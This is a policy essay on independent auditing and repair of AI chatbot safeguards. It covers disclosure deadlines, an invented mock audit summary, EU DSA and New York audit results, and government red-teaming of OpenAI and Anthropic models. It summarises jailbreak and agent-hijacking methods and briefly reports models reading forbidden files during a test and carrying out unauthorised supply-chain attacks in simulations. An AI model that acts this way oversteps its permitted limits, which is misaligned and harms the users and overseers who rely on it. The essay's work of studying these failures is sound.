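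If a company grants access voluntarily, the contract could give it a fixed period, perhaps three weeks, to point out errors and confidential details. The auditor would decide which factual corrections to accept, and an arbitrator would settle disputes about confidentiality. The auditor could publish everything else in the meantime. The company could not veto the findings or the opinion, and the summary would list any passage still in dispute.

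### Coordinated disclosure and its deadlines

Software security researchers have long faced the same conflict between warning users and helping attackers. Under coordinated disclosure, a researcher reports a flaw privately, the company works on a repair, and the researcher publishes the details after an agreed or fixed delay. Without a fixed delay, the company could keep asking for more time.

The CERT Coordination Center, a US organisation that helps researchers and companies handle software flaws, normally publishes flaws 45 days after the first report, whether or not a repair exists. Project Zero, a Google team that searches for serious flaws in widely used software, gives companies 90 days to repair a flaw. If they meet that deadline, Project Zero generally waits another 30 days before publishing technical details, so that users can install the update. It shortens the deadline to seven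 days if attackers are already using the flaw.

An auditor could use the same procedure for a flaw in an AI safeguard, but the periods need adjustment. Most people use chatbots that run on the company's own computers, so a repair can reach everyone at once, and users don't need 30 days to install it. This is a reason for shorter deadlines. Downloadable models are an exception, because the developer cannot repair copies that people already have.

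Secrecy is also less useful for many AI faults than for software flaws, which usually harm people when an attacker exploits them. A chatbot that misses a teenager's warning signs causes harm without any attacker, and publishing that weakness gives nobody a new way to cause harm. Coordinated disclosure makes sense for attack prompts, but the auditor can disclose this kind of fault as soon as the company has had time to check the facts.

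### Why some faults take longer to repair

Programmers can often fix a software flaw by changing a specific piece of code, then rerun the attack to confirm that it fails. How to repair a chatbot depends on which layer is faulty.

A company can change a filter, a system prompt or a detector's threshold within days. If alerts fail because reviewers are overworked, it has to hire and train people. If the model itself misses signs of danger spread across several messages, the company may have to collect new examples, retrain the model and repeat its other safety tests, since training can change behaviour that worked before.

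Quick repairs can also have serious side effects. Suppose that 1,500 of a million users are in danger, and a detector catches 85% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. The company lowers the detector's threshold to catch 95%, but the detector then wrongly flags 3%. It finds 150 more people in danger and produces about 20,000 more false alarms. Human reviewers have almost three times as many cases to read, which could delay the most urgent ones. If the company instead made the model more cautious, it might refuse to help with an essay on a novel about suicide. A retest therefore has to measure false alarms and over-refusals as well as the original fault.

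Some faults can be reduced but not eliminated, because a chatbot's answers vary and no test can cover everything a teenager might write. For these, "fixed" has to mean that the failure rate has fallen below a published limit. If the company can't get the rate below that limit, it should publish the rate and either add another protection or withdraw the feature.

### Flaw reports and protection for researchers

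People who find faults through ordinary accounts have no audit contract and may not know whom to tell. Brundage and colleagues warn that terms of service meant to deter misuse can also discourage honest research. Researchers may fear that a company will suspend their accounts or sue them.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, makes three proposals to address this problem. Researchers would use a standard flaw report and follow shared rules of engagement, so that companies could reproduce flaws and decide which were most urgent. Companies would set up disclosure programmes that accept many kinds of flaw and protect researchers from legal action. A shared system would send each report to everyone affected, because an attack on one company's model often works on others.

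Brundage and colleagues support similar legal protection for researchers who disclose flaws responsibly, avoid taking or misusing sensitive information, and obey other laws. It would protect them against account suspensions as well as lawsuits. Without waiting for legislation, companies could publish permission to test, provide a channel for reports and promise not to retaliate.

Companies have adopted some of this. In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a public programme that pays for reports of safety problems even when they are not security flaws. It covers attacks that hijack AI agents, leaks of the company's proprietary information, and ways of evading account restrictions. It excludes general jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's refusals, although OpenAI sometimes runs private programmes for particular harms, such as biological risks.

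A report that ChatGPT overlooks a teenager's scattered warning signs does not fit any of the main categories in OpenAI's programme. OpenAI may still consider a flaw that leads directly to user harm, but it also looks for "actionable, discrete remediation steps", so a fault that needs retraining might not qualify, however dangerous it is. The programme's announcement sets no deadline for repairs. The programme is useful for reporting some faults, but it is much narrower than what Longpre and colleagues proposed.

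### Deadlines by severity

A single deadline would not suit every fault, because a chatbot that supplies methods of self-harm needs a fix quickly, while a repair that requires retraining takes longer. For each serious finding, it would help to set one deadline for a temporary protection, such as a stricter filter, and a later one for a repair that passes a retest. Both periods would start when the auditor tells the company about the finding, so that an argument over the summary's wording could not delay the deadlines.

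The attorneys general asked companies to log incidents and corrective measures publicly, and gave 24 hours as an example of a response time for high-risk outputs. A day is enough to tighten a filter or switch off a feature, but usually not to complete and retest a lasting repair. The illustrative scheme below therefore uses the 24-hour figure for temporary protection in the worst cases, and takes its 45-day and 90-day periods from software.

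| Severity | Example | Temporary protection due | Repair and successful retest due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | The chatbot gives a teenager a method of self-harm | 24 hours | 45 days |
| Serious | The chatbot misses signs of danger, or a parent receives no alert | 14 days | 90 days |
| Moderate | The chatbot treats an ordinary essay question as a crisis | None | 180 days |

A company under pressure may rush out a poor repair, so the second deadline depends on the retest. If the company misses the deadline, the auditor can agree to a new date, but the summary should keep the original date and show how many days have gone by since then. Otherwise, a company could keep moving the date and never appear late.

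### A mock summary

The summary below is for ExampleChat, a product of Example AI, both invented. The brackets show 95% ranges, and a safeguard passes only if the top of its range is at or below the pass mark. Finding 2 is overdue. The company's repair more than halved the failure rate, but the chatbot still failed the retest and began refusing ordinary requests more often, which led to finding 4.

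| Entry | Published text |
|---|---|
| Product and dates | ExampleChat, teen version of the mobile app, model version 4.1, in English. Tests ran from 1 to 26 June 2026. Last update: 30 November 2026. |
| Opinion | Negative. The chatbot usually responds safely when a teenager mentions self-harm openly; it failed in 8 of 400 such conversations, or 2% (1–4%). It too often misses danger when the signs are spread over several messages. |
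| Scope | Replies about self-harm, detection of danger and alerts to linked parents. |
| Not tested | The age system and other languages, for lack of money. Real conversations that the detector did not flag, because Example AI refused access. |
| Access | Teen accounts with linked parents, alert logs and filter switches, for four weeks. The auditor repeated some tests through accounts unknown to the company. |
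| Method | 800 simulated conversations about distress, each from a different scenario; 400 ordinary requests; 200 tests of alerts. Two clinicians graded every reply. In the larger retest for finding 1, they read all the replies that an AI grader flagged and 300 that it cleared, so they may have missed some failures. |
| Conflicts of interest | Example AI chose the auditor and paid a fixed fee. The auditor had done no other work for the company in the previous 12 months. |
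| Withheld | Test conversations, two prompts that produced methods of self-harm, and the detector's threshold. The summary includes every finding. |
| Company's reply | Example AI accepts all four findings. For finding 2, it added a helpline banner on 13 July as a temporary protection and says that a lasting repair requires retraining. |
| Results lapse | On 31 May 2027, or earlier if the model, filters, system prompt or alert process changes substantially. |

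| Finding and severity | First test | Pass mark | Repair due | Latest retest | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Gave a method of self-harm (critical) | 2 of 800, or 0.25% (0.1–0.9%) | 0.1% | 24 July 2026 | 20 July: 0 of 3,000 (0–0.1%) | Repaired |
| 2. Missed signs of danger spread over several messages (serious) | 60 of 400, or 15% (12–19%) | 5% | 29 September 2026 | 22 September: 28 of 400, or 7% (5–10%) | **Overdue by 62 days.** New date: 31 January 2027 |
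| 3. Sent no alert to a linked parent (serious) | 24 of 200, or 12% (8–17%) | 5% | 29 September 2026 | 15 September: 3 of 200, or 1.5% (0.5–4.3%) | Repaired |
| 4. Refused ordinary requests or treated them as crises (moderate) | 12 of 400, or 3% (2–5%); passed | 6% | 21 March 2027 | 22 September: 26 of 400, or 6.5% (4–9%) | Open; appeared after the repair for finding 2 |

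## What published audits under existing laws show

The audit reports that companies publish under the EU's Digital Services Act are the nearest real counterparts to the ExampleChat summary. They are the largest public record of independent audits of content safeguards, but most concern social networks, marketplaces, pornography sites and search engines, not chatbots. ChatGPT's first audit is not due for publication until 2028. The existing reports are still useful because the audits are repeated every year, so a reader can follow a fault from one report to the next.

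### Results of the first two rounds

Nineteen services published audits in the first round, in late 2024, and 23 published them a year later. According to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026), auditors' conclusions on individual obligations improved between the two rounds, but their overall opinions barely changed.

| | First round (2024) | Second round (2025) |
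|---|---|---|
| **Conclusions on single obligations** | | |
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |
| **Overall opinions** | | |
| Positive | 0 of 19 | 1 of 23 |
| Positive with comments | 1 of 19 | 1 of 23 |
| Negative | 16 of 19 | 19 of 23 |
| No overall opinion | 2 of 19 | 2 of 23 |

*From regulation to reality*, an article in KPMG's magazine Compact, gives a higher figure for the first round, 18 negative reports out of 19. The two counts are compatible because Wikipedia was the only service with no negative conclusion on any obligation, and auditors apparently gave two of the other 18 no overall opinion.

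Negative overall opinions are common because a single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative, and a large service has about 70 obligations. If a service had an independent 99% chance of meeting each obligation, it would still have about an even chance of a negative overall opinion.

KPMG sells these audits, and its first-round clients included TikTok and AliExpress, so it is partly assessing its own work. Its figures match the company documents for Google and X (formerly Twitter). But the three shares it reports for individual obligations add up to 100%, so KPMG seems to have left out every obligation on which an auditor reached no conclusion. The second round also included four new services, among them the pornography site Stripchat, which received the only fully positive opinion.

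The average also hides weaker results on the duties closest to content safeguards. KPMG's second-round figures for these duties do include the cases without a conclusion:

| Duty | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect minors (Article 28.1) | 52% | 24% | 10% | 14% |
| Assess systemic risks (Article 34.1) | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Reduce systemic risks (Article 35.1) | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |

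The share of negative conclusions on protecting minors did not change from the first round. Fewer than a third of services got a fully positive conclusion on reducing systemic risks, the duty that will matter most when an auditor examines how ChatGPT treats teenagers.

### Google's failures and repairs

Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025) describes the company's second audit, by the accounting firm EY. EY found that five Google services, including Search and YouTube, met 331 of 352 obligations, or 94%. Each service failed at least one, so all five received a negative overall opinion.

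Google objects that this rule gives an inaccurate picture because a negative conclusion can result from poor documentation, an isolated event or a fault that the company has already repaired. One of its examples supports the objection. Google Shopping failed an obligation because its policy on product ratings lacked a concise summary, and the overall opinion gives that failure the same weight as a failure to protect children.

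Google says it has repaired 18 of the 21 faults behind the negative conclusions, leaving three unrepaired. EY assessed the 11 repairs that Google completed during the audit. Google completed the other seven after the period that EY examined, so its statement is the only evidence for them until the next audit.

Nine of the 11 repairs that EY assessed concerned faults from the first audit. These nine are the clearest evidence in these documents that a company repairs what an auditor reports, but they don't show that publication caused the repairs. A company receives its audit up to three months before it has to publish the report, must answer the recommendations in any case, and risks a fine if it breaks the law.

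EY also recommended a schedule of six months for repairing several faults, from 28 August 2025 to 28 February 2026, and Google said it was working to meet it. Some of Google's promises were vague. EY found that YouTube had not published 23 of its policies and terms in two of the EU's 24 official languages. Google promised to assess those documents and make changes "to the extent necessary and appropriate". An outsider cannot tell from this promise what Google would have to do to complete the repair.

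For the obligations above, EY treated a control as inadequate if it worked properly for less than 95% of the period or if its error rate exceeded 5%. EY could also fail a service for a serious fault within those limits. A 5% error rate may be acceptable for translated terms, but if an auditor applied the same limit to the self-harm safeguard, a chatbot could fail to alert one parent in 20 and still pass, unless the auditor judged the missed alerts serious enough to fail it.

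### What became of X's findings

X's first auditor, the consultancy FTI Consulting, made several serious criticisms in its *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* (2024). X answered them one by one in its *Audit Implementation Report* (2024), then hired the accounting firm BDO for the next audit. The table follows five of the issues through BDO's *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025).

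| FTI Consulting's finding, August 2024 | X's reply, September 2024 | BDO's result, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Age checks accept whatever age users enter (negative) | Refused; would wait for EU guidelines | Apparently positive |
| Public reports omit the grounds for complaints and the error rates of automated moderation (negative) | Promised for the last quarter of 2024 | Apparently positive |
| Risk assessment is not rigorous (negative) | Refused while the European Commission investigates | No conclusion |
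| X cannot show that its measures reduce risk (negative) | Refused while the Commission investigates | No conclusion |
| Unclear procedures for suspending repeat offenders (positive with comments) | Promised for the second and third quarters of 2025 | Design checked, but not operation |

The "apparently positive" entries are an inference. BDO reached no negative conclusions. In its reply to the second audit, X (2025) lists the obligations on which BDO had comments, and neither age checks nor public reporting is among them.

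The fault in public reporting seems to have been repaired in the normal way, since the auditor found it, the company gave a date for fixing it, and the next auditor was apparently satisfied.

The result on age checks is much harder to interpret. FTI Consulting had recommended checking a user's stated age against a trusted database or an estimate. X replied that minors were a very small proportion of its users, that the law did not prescribe particular measures, and that the standard FTI Consulting cited would require it to collect extra personal data. It preferred to wait for the Commission's guidelines, which appeared in July 2025, two weeks after the period BDO examined had ended. Neither of X's replies records a change to its age checks. X may have made one anyway, or BDO may have used a less demanding benchmark, so the change from a negative to a positive conclusion does not establish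 that X's age checks improved.

BDO's audit left X's promised repair to its suspension process largely untested. X reported that between August 2024 and June 2025 it had no cases requiring it to suspend someone for frequently posting clearly illegal content, so BDO checked only how X had designed its procedure. BDO did the same for 13 other obligations. It rated all 14 "positive with comments" and recommended no changes, so X planned none.

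FTI Consulting criticized X for judging its measures by how much forbidden content users reported after X's own systems had missed it. It found no other test of whether the measures worked. The same criticism would apply to a chatbot company that judged its safeguards only by complaints from parents, because parents rarely see the conversations in which the chatbot overlooked a teenager's distress.

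### When the regulator reached a different conclusion

The EU's Digital Services Act requires X to keep a searchable public record of its advertisements. In 2024 FTI Consulting concluded that X complied but recommended better search functions. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for breaking transparency rules. KPMG explains that the advertisement record lacked essential data and was hard to access.

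X then promised better search, faster responses and more information about each advertisement, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*. An independent auditor will check the changes. Even a demanding auditor had passed something the regulator later found unlawful, and X committed to a fuller repair only after a fine. This is a single case, but it suggests that an audit finding has more effect when a regulator is prepared to act on it.

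### Changing the auditor, or keeping a critical one

Albert reports in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* that of the 19 services with two rounds of audits, only X and AliExpress changed auditors. He sees X's choice as a sign that companies can replace an inconvenient auditor with a more deferential one. X's new auditor, BDO, belongs to the European Contact Group, an association of audit firms that advises its members to withhold conclusions in many cases where the Commission is investigating, so X could have predicted that BDO would do so.

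The timing fits Albert's interpretation but does not prove X's motive. The Act allows a company to change auditors, and rotating auditors can protect their independence. X's two replies to its auditors do not explain the change. To make such changes easier to judge, a company that replaces its auditor after a negative conclusion should have to publish its reasons, and the new auditor should have to address each of the old findings.

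Neither keeping a critical auditor nor publishing its findings has led Pornhub to fix its failure to protect minors. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes the third round of reports, some of which companies have yet to publish. Pornhub's auditor, FTI Consulting, found this failure for the second year in a row. Pornhub again refused to verify ages across its site, arguing that this would push people towards less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. FTI Consulting rejected the argument. Parents can now read about this serious weakness and Pornhub's reasons for leaving it in place.

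### Grok and other generative features

X's social network includes Grok, a chatbot that can also generate images. In 2024 FTI Consulting recommended that X identify and label AI-generated images, audio and video, and that its risk assessments cover every current part of the platform. X declined to act on either recommendation until the Commission completed its investigation. None of the 72 points in FTI Consulting's summary of its main findings mentions Grok. A year later, BDO reached no conclusion on whether X had properly assessed and reduced its systemic risks.

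On 26 January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into Grok under those duties. Bellissens (2026) explains in *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance* that people had used Grok extensively to produce nude images of women and children. Labels would not have stopped Grok from making the images. A risk assessment that covered Grok might have identified the danger, but two rounds of audits had not given the public a conclusion on Grok's safeguards.

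An auditor who follows the European Contact Group's advice may again withhold a conclusion while this investigation continues. X's own 2026 risk assessment is little help. According to Scott and Jahangir, X acknowledged that AI makes fake intimate images cheaper to produce but mostly treated them as content that people create elsewhere and bring to the platform.

Other companies' reports have begun to cover risks closer to the running example. Google's 2026 assessment adds the risks of people using AI when thinking about suicide or self-harm and of people forming unhealthy relationships with chatbots. TikTok reported labelling 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year, about 70% of them automatically. But Scott and Jahangir note that it was unclear whether this covered all the AI-generated videos on the platform. Without the total, readers cannot calculate how many TikTok missed.

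Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors, platforms should not turn on AI chatbots automatically for children. Auditors can use this as a more concrete criterion and check it easily by opening a teen account.

### Who sets the benchmarks

In *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, Holznagel criticises auditors for judging companies by the companies' own interpretations of the law. Under its contract with Meta, Facebook's owner, EY would not give legal interpretations, so Facebook supplied its own definitions. It defined a "timely" answer to a complaint as one within 72 hours, and "frequently" posting clearly illegal content as seven violations in a year, after which it would suspend the user for 24 hours. Holznagel found no instance of EY calling any of Facebook's definitions inadequate.

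In its audit of X, BDO also made X responsible for interpreting the requirements and developing benchmarks where needed. BDO warned that different acceptable benchmarks could give materially different results.

The auditors' position has some justification. The Act does not define words such as "timely", the Commission's audit rules require auditors to draw on the company's benchmarks, and an accounting firm has no authority to settle what a law means. Holznagel answers that auditors cannot assess compliance with the Act without interpreting it, even if they sometimes disagree. His argument is stronger, because an auditor can say that 72 hours seems too long, and explain why, without settling the law. Publishing the benchmark also has some value, since it lets outsiders criticise Facebook's definition.

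### Paperwork and effects

A second criticism is that auditors examined procedures more closely than results. Albert reviewed all 19 first-round reports and found that auditors mostly checked whether a company had documented its risk assessment and linked each risk to a measure. They seldom asked whether the company had identified the right risks or whether the measures worked. They usually recommended clearer policies or better records.

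Holznagel found few signs of ambitious testing. For example, EY reported inspecting "a submission" through Facebook's system for reporting illegal content and confirming that the user received an automatic receipt. He would have liked auditors to send many reports through different accounts and measure how Facebook handled them. EY, KPMG and Deloitte also stated that they gave no opinion on the design or operation of algorithmic systems. In its YouTube audit, EY gave the reason that algorithms may be biased or fail to work as intended, which Holznagel regards as a reason to test them.

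The criticism does not apply equally to every audit. KPMG found that in the second round Booking.com's auditor mainly tested compliance directly. Zalando's auditor never considered the company's internal controls strong enough to rely on, so it always did at least some direct testing. No auditor relied on controls alone to assess recommender systems. But a direct test may only check that a notice went out on time. KPMG also found limited evidence that companies' repairs to their content moderation would last.

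Companies can also limit what an auditor sees. FTI Consulting noted that it had less evidence in some areas because X considered certain information commercially or legally privileged. Readers cannot tell from the published report how much this affected each conclusion.

Auditors do not necessarily write for the public. The law makes BDO's report public, but BDO stated that it was intended only for X, the Commission and the national regulator, and that nobody else should rely on it. BDO accepted no responsibility to anyone but X.

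### No opinion during an investigation

In the first round of audits, EY reached no conclusion on 14 of Facebook's obligations, and KPMG skipped six of TikTok's. Albert counts four services without a conclusion on systemic risks, namely Facebook, TikTok, Instagram and AliExpress. In the second round, BDO withheld conclusions on ten of X's obligations.

The auditors argue that the Commission may have important evidence they have not seen. BDO said it did not have enough documentation of the Commission's reasons or criteria to design suitable tests. X stressed that this was beyond its control and said it had controls and processes for all ten obligations. Albert suspects that auditors also fear being sued or disciplined if the Commission later contradicts them.

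Holznagel finds no provision in the Act that allows auditors to skip these obligations. He adds that an investigation makes an independent check more useful, and that FTI Consulting reached conclusions about X's risk assessment while the Commission was investigating it. An auditor could describe the evidence it had, reach a conclusion on that basis, and warn that the Commission might know more, which would inform the public far better than saying nothing. According to Albert, the Commission has not formally said whether it accepts the practice of skipping obligations.

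Auditors also differ in how they turn missing conclusions into an overall opinion. BDO gave X a negative opinion because of ten skipped obligations, and said X would otherwise have received "positive with comments". EY had a similar problem with Facebook and Instagram and gave no overall opinion. A reader who compared only the overall opinions would think X had done worse in its audit.

### What a rising pass rate can show

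Suppose a company fails 11 of 100 obligations in the first year and repairs nothing. In the second year, the auditor reaches no conclusion on ten obligations because of an investigation, and six of those ten had failed the year before. That leaves five failures among 90 obligations, so the published failure share falls from 11% to about 6%, the same fall KPMG reports across all services.

This did not happen in general, since auditors skipped obligations in both rounds and Google repaired real faults. But it shows why the number of missing conclusions should be reported next to the pass rate. BDO's audit of X covered 75 obligations and found no failures among the 65 on which it reached a conclusion. Depending on the other ten, the true share of failures could be from zero to 13%. BDO tested only 51 of the 75, or 68%, in operation.

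A fairer comparison would use the same services and obligations in both years, and would separate repairs from changes of auditor or benchmark. That will be difficult in the third round because the criteria have changed. Auditors now have to consider the guidelines on minors, and Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* notes that the third cycle also adds a code of conduct on disinformation. A lower pass rate in 2026 could mean that auditors had become stricter, even if the services had not changed.

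Rising pass rates are reasonable evidence that companies are getting better at meeting and documenting specific duties, but poor evidence that users encounter less harm. Scott and Jahangir point out that the reports do not address whether companies are keeping people safe. A chatbot company could raise its pass rate by publishing a clearer crisis policy in every EU language, even if its chatbot still failed to recognize the same proportion of teenagers in danger.

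### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers software that employers use to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the results. Unlike the European reports, this summary must contain numbers, mainly the impact ratio, which is the selection rate for one group divided by the rate for the group selected most often. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can post a low one and continue to use the tool.

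For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that the law requires employers to give applicants. The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use such software, and the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools do, and outsiders cannot easily check. The researchers called the result "null compliance" because a missing report could mean either that the law did not apply or that the employer had ignored it.

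Enforcement did little to resolve the uncertainty. The New York State Comptroller's office reported in *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025) that New York City's consumer protection department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

The European system avoids much of this problem because the Commission publishes a list of the services that need an audit, so anyone can notice a missing report. California's rules for companion chatbots resemble New York's in that the company's own assessment determines whether a change to its chatbot requires a new audit. If no audit appears, parents will not know whether the change was harmless or the company misjudged it. A public register of these decisions, with a short reason for each, would let outsiders challenge them.

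## What tests done with the company's help have found and fixed

The audits published in Europe and New York seldom show how long a repair took. Cooperative tests, in which a company gives an outside body access or information, can show this more directly because the testers report faults to the people who can fix them. But these tests are narrower than audits, because the testers usually try to break one safeguard and don't judge whether the company meets a standard.

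### Government tests of OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025

The UK's AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards institute NIST, have done much of this work. Both government bodies test OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems under voluntary agreements.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) gives the fastest repair time in any of these cases. In July 2025, CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer and use websites for a person. It found two software flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker. CAISI then combined them with a method of hijacking the agent, and the attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have controlled the computers the agent could access in that session and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI says it fixed the problem within one business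 day.

The attack needed several weaknesses at once, so removing any one of them might have stopped it. That is much easier than retraining a model. OpenAI does not say which part it changed, how many attempts the 50% figure is based on, or whether CAISI tried the attack again afterwards.

AISI's work with OpenAI lasted longer, from May to August 2025. AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse for universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that work on many forbidden requests without being redesigned for each one. OpenAI provided unreleased versions of the safeguards, models without some of their usual restrictions, its internal policies and the written reasoning of its monitoring models. It also switched off account bans for the testers. The teams met about once a week, and AISI sent more than a dozen detailed reports. The reports led to product changes, changes in how OpenAI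 enforced its policies, and further training of its classifiers. One group of faults had let harmful material pass in or out without any moderation.

The one-day figure covers two flaws. OpenAI does not say how many of the more than a dozen other reports led to a completed repair or how long those repairs took.

Anthropic gave the two institutes similar access to its classifiers, including their live scores and a list of known weaknesses. The company's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how testers misled the classifiers with false context, disguised harmful requests and built a system that improved attacks automatically. Anthropic patched the faults involving false context. One universal jailbreak exposed a deeper weakness, so the company redesigned the safeguard instead of blocking only that attack. The account covers about a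 year and gives no failure rates or repair times.

The institutes left it to the companies to publish the details. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) and the AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* are short statements that refer readers to the companies' posts. Press coverage relied on the same posts. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* reports that OpenAI's engineers initially believed the agent's flaws were harmless, but OpenAI attributes that belief to CAISI.

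### New attacks after each repair

In 2026, AISI turned to safeguards against cyberattacks. Its testers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify the final version because the copy it received had a configuration fault. OpenAI says the final version blocked all the verified serious attacks from its other outside testers, but does not say whether it blocked AISI's.

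OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that AISI also found universal jailbreaks in the next model, in every round of cyber testing and often within hours. The attacks could keep working through long tasks and did not appear to make the model less capable. By the model's launch in July, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block each attack AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

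A company can fix every flaw that testers found and still have a weak safeguard. A useful retest would repeat the old attacks and also give skilled testers a set amount of time to find a new one that works.

OpenAI reports that an attack it discovered itself succeeded on 10% of a set of hacking tasks before the repair and on none afterward. Readers need the same two figures for attacks that outsiders find.

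Four private testing organisations also examined GPT-5.6, starting on 3 June. OpenAI says it dealt with all their findings before launch. The system card appeared on 9 July, so each repair should have taken about five weeks at most. But OpenAI does not say how many findings there were or whether the testers confirmed the repairs.

These times do not show how quickly an ordinary attacker could succeed, because testers can, for example, see why a monitor blocked them and adjust the next attempt. OpenAI (2026) also warns that some outside cyber tests use lowered safeguards to measure what a model can do, so their results do not describe the public product.

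### A repair that a government body checked

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, wrote on X that day that his team had needed only a few hours to get harmful answers to single questions. After two more days of testing, the attack sometimes worked on tasks with several steps.

Three days later, the US government imposed export controls on the model, and Anthropic withdrew it. SiliconANGLE could not establish whether AISI's attack had contributed to the decision. It cites a Wall Street Journal report that an attack reported by Amazon, an Anthropic partner, had alarmed the Commerce Department.

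After Amazon reported the technique, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks it in more than 99% of cases. The Miami Herald reported that CAISI tested and approved the new safeguards before the government lifted the controls on 30 June. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, describes the result as a "fragile truce" between the company and the administration.

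This is the clearest example here of an outside body confirming a repair. CAISI is independent of Anthropic, but it belongs to the department whose secretary announced the end of the controls, so it was not a neutral observer of the dispute. The 99% figure covers only one technique. The repair also made things worse for some users, because the new classifier blocks more harmless coding requests.

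The 18 days between the order and its removal are not a normal repair time either, because Anthropic could not sell its most powerful model until the government was satisfied. A private report from a tester puts far less pressure on a company.

### Refusal rates for GPT-6 Astra

SecureBio, an organisation that tests biological safeguards, compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the strongest version of GPT-5.6, called Sol. OpenAI published both the harmful requests that got through and the harmless ones that the safeguards refused:

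| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests not refused | 33.8% | 17.1% |
| Harmless requests refused | 1.0% | 4.7% |

The failure rate fell by about half, but over-refusal rose almost fivefold. OpenAI does not give the number of requests tested alongside these rates, so readers cannot calculate an error range. SecureBio has also noted that some answers the safeguards let through can be far more dangerous than others.

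Four private organisations looked for jailbreaks in Astra and found none that met OpenAI's criteria. To qualify, an attack had to get the model to do things OpenAI's policies forbid while leaving it able to do the task well. OpenAI's own searches found new attacks that got the model to help with hacking, and the company says it introduced measures against them.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company also repeated attacks from earlier testing periods, a sensible precaution against old faults returning. A team also responds to new reports around the clock. But OpenAI ran the repeat tests itself, so they do not replace a retest by the people who found the faults.

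### Who rates the severity

Companies often decide how serious an outsider's finding is. An outside partner testing Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 saw the model exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files it should not have been able to reach. Anthropic disclosed the incident and rated it low severity, which may be right, but readers have only the company's judgement to rely on.

Anthropic and OpenAI both want a shared scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks. *Redeploying Fable 5* proposes one that Anthropic has begun to develop with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, and OpenAI says it is working on a common rating with industry partners. A shared scale would make it easier to see whether companies fix the worst faults first. It would be more convincing if independent testers helped write it and applied it themselves, because a company that misses the deadline for fixing a critical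 fault has an obvious reason to call the fault moderate.

### What the testers publish themselves

The AI Security Institute (AISI) now publishes some findings under its own name. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart and finds that, for some kinds of harmful request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to break the newer one's safeguards. This is good evidence that some safeguards have improved, but it comes from only one pair of models and does not show whether particular repairs caused the improvement.

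AISI also publishes criticism of named models. In September 2026, less than a month after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI reported that in simulations the model carried out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models had. That finding concerns the model's own conduct rather than a safeguard against users, but it shows that a government tester can publish an unwelcome result. Neither company explained in its 2025 post what AISI and CAISI may publish without its consent. Private testers can have less freedom, since some OpenAI contracts require the company's approval before publication.

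In most of these cases, the company still supplies the most detailed account:

| Test | Main published account | Failure rate | Reported repair | Outside confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, ChatGPT Agent | OpenAI | About 50% for one attack; attempts not given | One business day | None reported |
| AISI, OpenAI's biological safeguards | OpenAI | None | Several kinds; no dates | AISI considered the whole system substantially stronger |
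| CAISI and AISI, Anthropic's classifiers | Anthropic | None | Patches and a redesign; no dates | None reported |
| AISI, GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 100% of requests supplied; number not given | Several updates | AISI could not check the final version |
| AISI, GPT-5.6 | OpenAI | None | Work on each reported attack before launch | None reported |
| Four private testers, GPT-5.6 | OpenAI | None | All findings before launch | None reported |
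| Amazon's report, Fable 5 | Anthropic and the press | Below 1% for one technique after repair | 18 days after the government's order | CAISI |

### How little this covers self-harm

Most of these tests concern biological weapons or cyberattacks. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI's red-team lead says that breaking one model's safeguards took about five hours for a narrow set of biological requests and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. The speaker attributes the difference to companies' investment in protecting against a small group of risks.

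A quick repair to a biological safeguard is therefore weak evidence that the same company will quickly improve its replies to distressed teenagers. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* says that outside experts help the company run tests on a variety of policy topics. These tests may improve the product, but the company runs them, and parents would still need the findings and retest results.

### An outside grade for outside testing

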